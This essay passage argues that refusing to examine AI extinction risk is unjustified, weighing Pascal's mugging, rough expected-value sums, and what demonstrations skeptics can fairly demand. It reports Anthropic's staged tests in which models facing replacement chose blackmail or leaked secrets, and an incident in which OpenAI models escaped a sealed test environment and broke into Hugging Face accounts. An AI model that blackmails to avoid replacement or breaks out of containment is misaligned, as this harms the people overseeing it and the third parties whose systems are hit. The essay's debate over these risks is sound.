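A standing refusal to consider AI risk would also have to meet the conditions for a fair refusal. No theorem or law supports it. The nearest thing to one is the tendency of research to get harder, but how quickly it gets harder varies, and progress can continue if researchers put in enough extra effort.

It is also hard to define which papers a standing refusal would cover. The evidence that matters may be in a dull report about a security failure or a test of laboratory skills, with no mention of extinction, which an editor would find harder to recognise than a paper called "AI will kill us all". A rule narrow enough to spare such reports would let through most work on AI risk, and a wide one would exclude ordinary safety work.

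Most of the failed predictions that skeptics can cite were about things other than AI catastrophe. They justify distrusting confident dates, including those in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and, in one ending, wipes out humanity.

Wrongly dismissing a warning about AI could do far more harm than wrongly refusing to examine a perpetual motion machine. An inventor whose machine works can still run it without a patent, and an appeal board can reverse the refusal. If a dismissed warning proves right and everyone dies, nobody can correct the mistake.

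Skeptics reply that huge stakes should not justify every speculation, which is the worry behind Pascal's mugging. In the interview with Into AI Safety, Thorstad said that people are right not to care about very small probabilities, but admitted that this is hard to turn into a rule without creating other problems.

The reply is sound where the probability really is minute, but a rough calculation shows how much an inquiry's value depends on that probability. Suppose an inquiry would remove one-thousandth of whatever risk exists, counting only the 8 billion people now alive. If the chance of extinction is 1 per cent, the inquiry saves 80,000 lives on average. Thorstad mentions charities that save a life for about $5,000, so saving as many lives at that price would cost $400 million. If the chance is one in a million, the inquiry saves eight lives on average and is worth $40,000.

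A skeptic can dispute the invented figure of one-thousandth, since an inquiry might achieve nothing, or do harm by persuading governments to race. But someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent can't dismiss it as a Pascal's mugging. To make that reply, a skeptic has to defend a far smaller number, and none of the grounds considered so far supports one.

### Asking for a working model

The remaining condition is that people whose claims are refused must have some way to get them reconsidered. For perpetual motion, they can submit a working model, which would do no harm in an examiner's office. Skeptics cannot reasonably ask for the same kind of proof from people who warn about AI, because nobody can safely demonstrate a catastrophe.

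Even a partial demonstration can go wrong. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) describes an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in 1954. The bomb's designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons, but it reached 15. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand to serious levels of radiation.

Skeptics could therefore reasonably ask to see each part of the danger demonstrated separately, under secure conditions. Tests could check whether a system can do something dangerous when asked, whether it acts against instructions without being asked to, whether it can escape the environment its developers confine it to, and whether it can do the research needed to improve itself. If every test came back negative with each new generation of models, that would be real evidence for the skeptics. One positive result would support only the step of the argument it tested.

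In June 2025 Anthropic reported staged tests of sixteen models from several companies in fictional workplaces. When faced with replacement or a conflict with their goals, many of the models sometimes chose blackmail or leaked secrets. Anthropic had deliberately left them few other options, and said it had seen no such behaviour in real use. The tests show that such behaviour is possible, but they provide little evidence of how often it would happen elsewhere, because people wrote the scenarios.

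An unplanned demonstration followed in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a sealed testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", according to Hindustan Times' *The machine that picked its own lock* (2026). A week later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* that the models had reached four accounts, but researchers said the attack was noisy and old-fashioned and that defenders could have stopped it.

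People drew different lessons. In *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) objected to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's viral description of secret "AI civilizations" inside OpenAI. Marcus quoted the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who agreed that the systems had done unexpectedly bad things and that testing needed to become much safer, but thought Patel's language misleading. In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, Barry (2026) wrote for the research group Epoch AI that the group had already expected, based on experts and benchmarks, that the best models could carry out such an attack.

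In the incident, a system got out of its test environment, so skeptics who had said this would never happen should change their minds. But the incident doesn't show that a system could keep control against people trying to stop it, so it barely weakens the position of skeptics who had said that defenders would cope.

Skeptics have done some of the testing on self-improvement themselves. Kapoor and colleagues asked AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between tasks that a computer can check and tasks that need judgement. The Riemann proof, which came out ten days later, fits that distinction. But a computer can also check much of AI research, such as whether a program runs faster. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with better models, as a fair examiner should.

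They have also chosen a test that the other side could pass. The patent office required Mouillard to supply a glider that someone could already fly, which was beyond his means. Demanding proof that AI can destroy the world would be worse, because a successful demonstration would leave nobody to judge it.

### A reader, a journal and a government

How much justification a refusal needs also depends on who is refusing. A person may decline to read about AI risk simply because they lack time. Thorstad told Into AI Safety that people kept asking him to answer forum posts and Discord chats, and that he preferred to respond to work with the standing of serious scholarship. This is a sensible way to ration attention, and it harms nobody, because others can read what he skips. But it gives him no grounds for saying that the unread posts are wrong.

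A journal has more influence. It may reject a poor paper about AI risk, or limit repeated submissions, as the computer science journals do with P versus NP. But if journals rejected papers for concluding that AI is dangerous, scholars who answer only published arguments would have none to answer, and the resulting lack of published arguments would look like evidence against the risk.

Organisations can also set priorities without refusing to consider anything. AlgorithmWatch's *Position Paper* concentrates on present and near-term harms and objects to the "outsized attention" given to superintelligence, but accepts that long-term risks need consideration. Thorstad similarly said in the interview that fear of extinction had drawn funds away from poverty and disease, and that the term "AI safety" had come to refer mainly to extinction, to the neglect of dangers such as military AI. These are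 reasons to spend less on the subject, but deciding how much less requires examining it.

A government has the least excuse for declining to inquire. It can compel companies to disclose tests that outsiders can't see, and if it is wrong to decline, the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision. An inquiry also commits it to very little, since ministers can ask for evidence and take no further action if it is weak.

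In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who formerly led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, estimated that without a slowdown there was a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. A reader may dismiss the number, and a journal may ask for a better argument, but a government that doubts it should still ask him how he arrived at it.

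### Changes of mind

Some prominent people have become more worried. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that he used to think machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. In April 2025 the researcher Ege Erdil did not think an intelligence explosion was plausible. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that by November 2026 Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that such an explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

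Others have moved the other way. *my ai vibes are shifting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cut its estimate of the chance of doom from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. One reason was that the chips and energy for AI looked very expensive, though the writer admitted to not having done the sums. A reader replied that it was unclear how the reasons justified so large a fall. Thorstad told Into AI Safety that many people had been "souring a little bit" on the singularity. Some had dropped that argument but were still concerned about AI, because they thought other arguments had improved.

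In the November debate, Erdil faced Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and put the chance of an explosion before 2029 above 50 per cent. The two agreed that the gap between their estimates was not huge and that the world needs a plan under either estimate, though Patel had expected them to clash.
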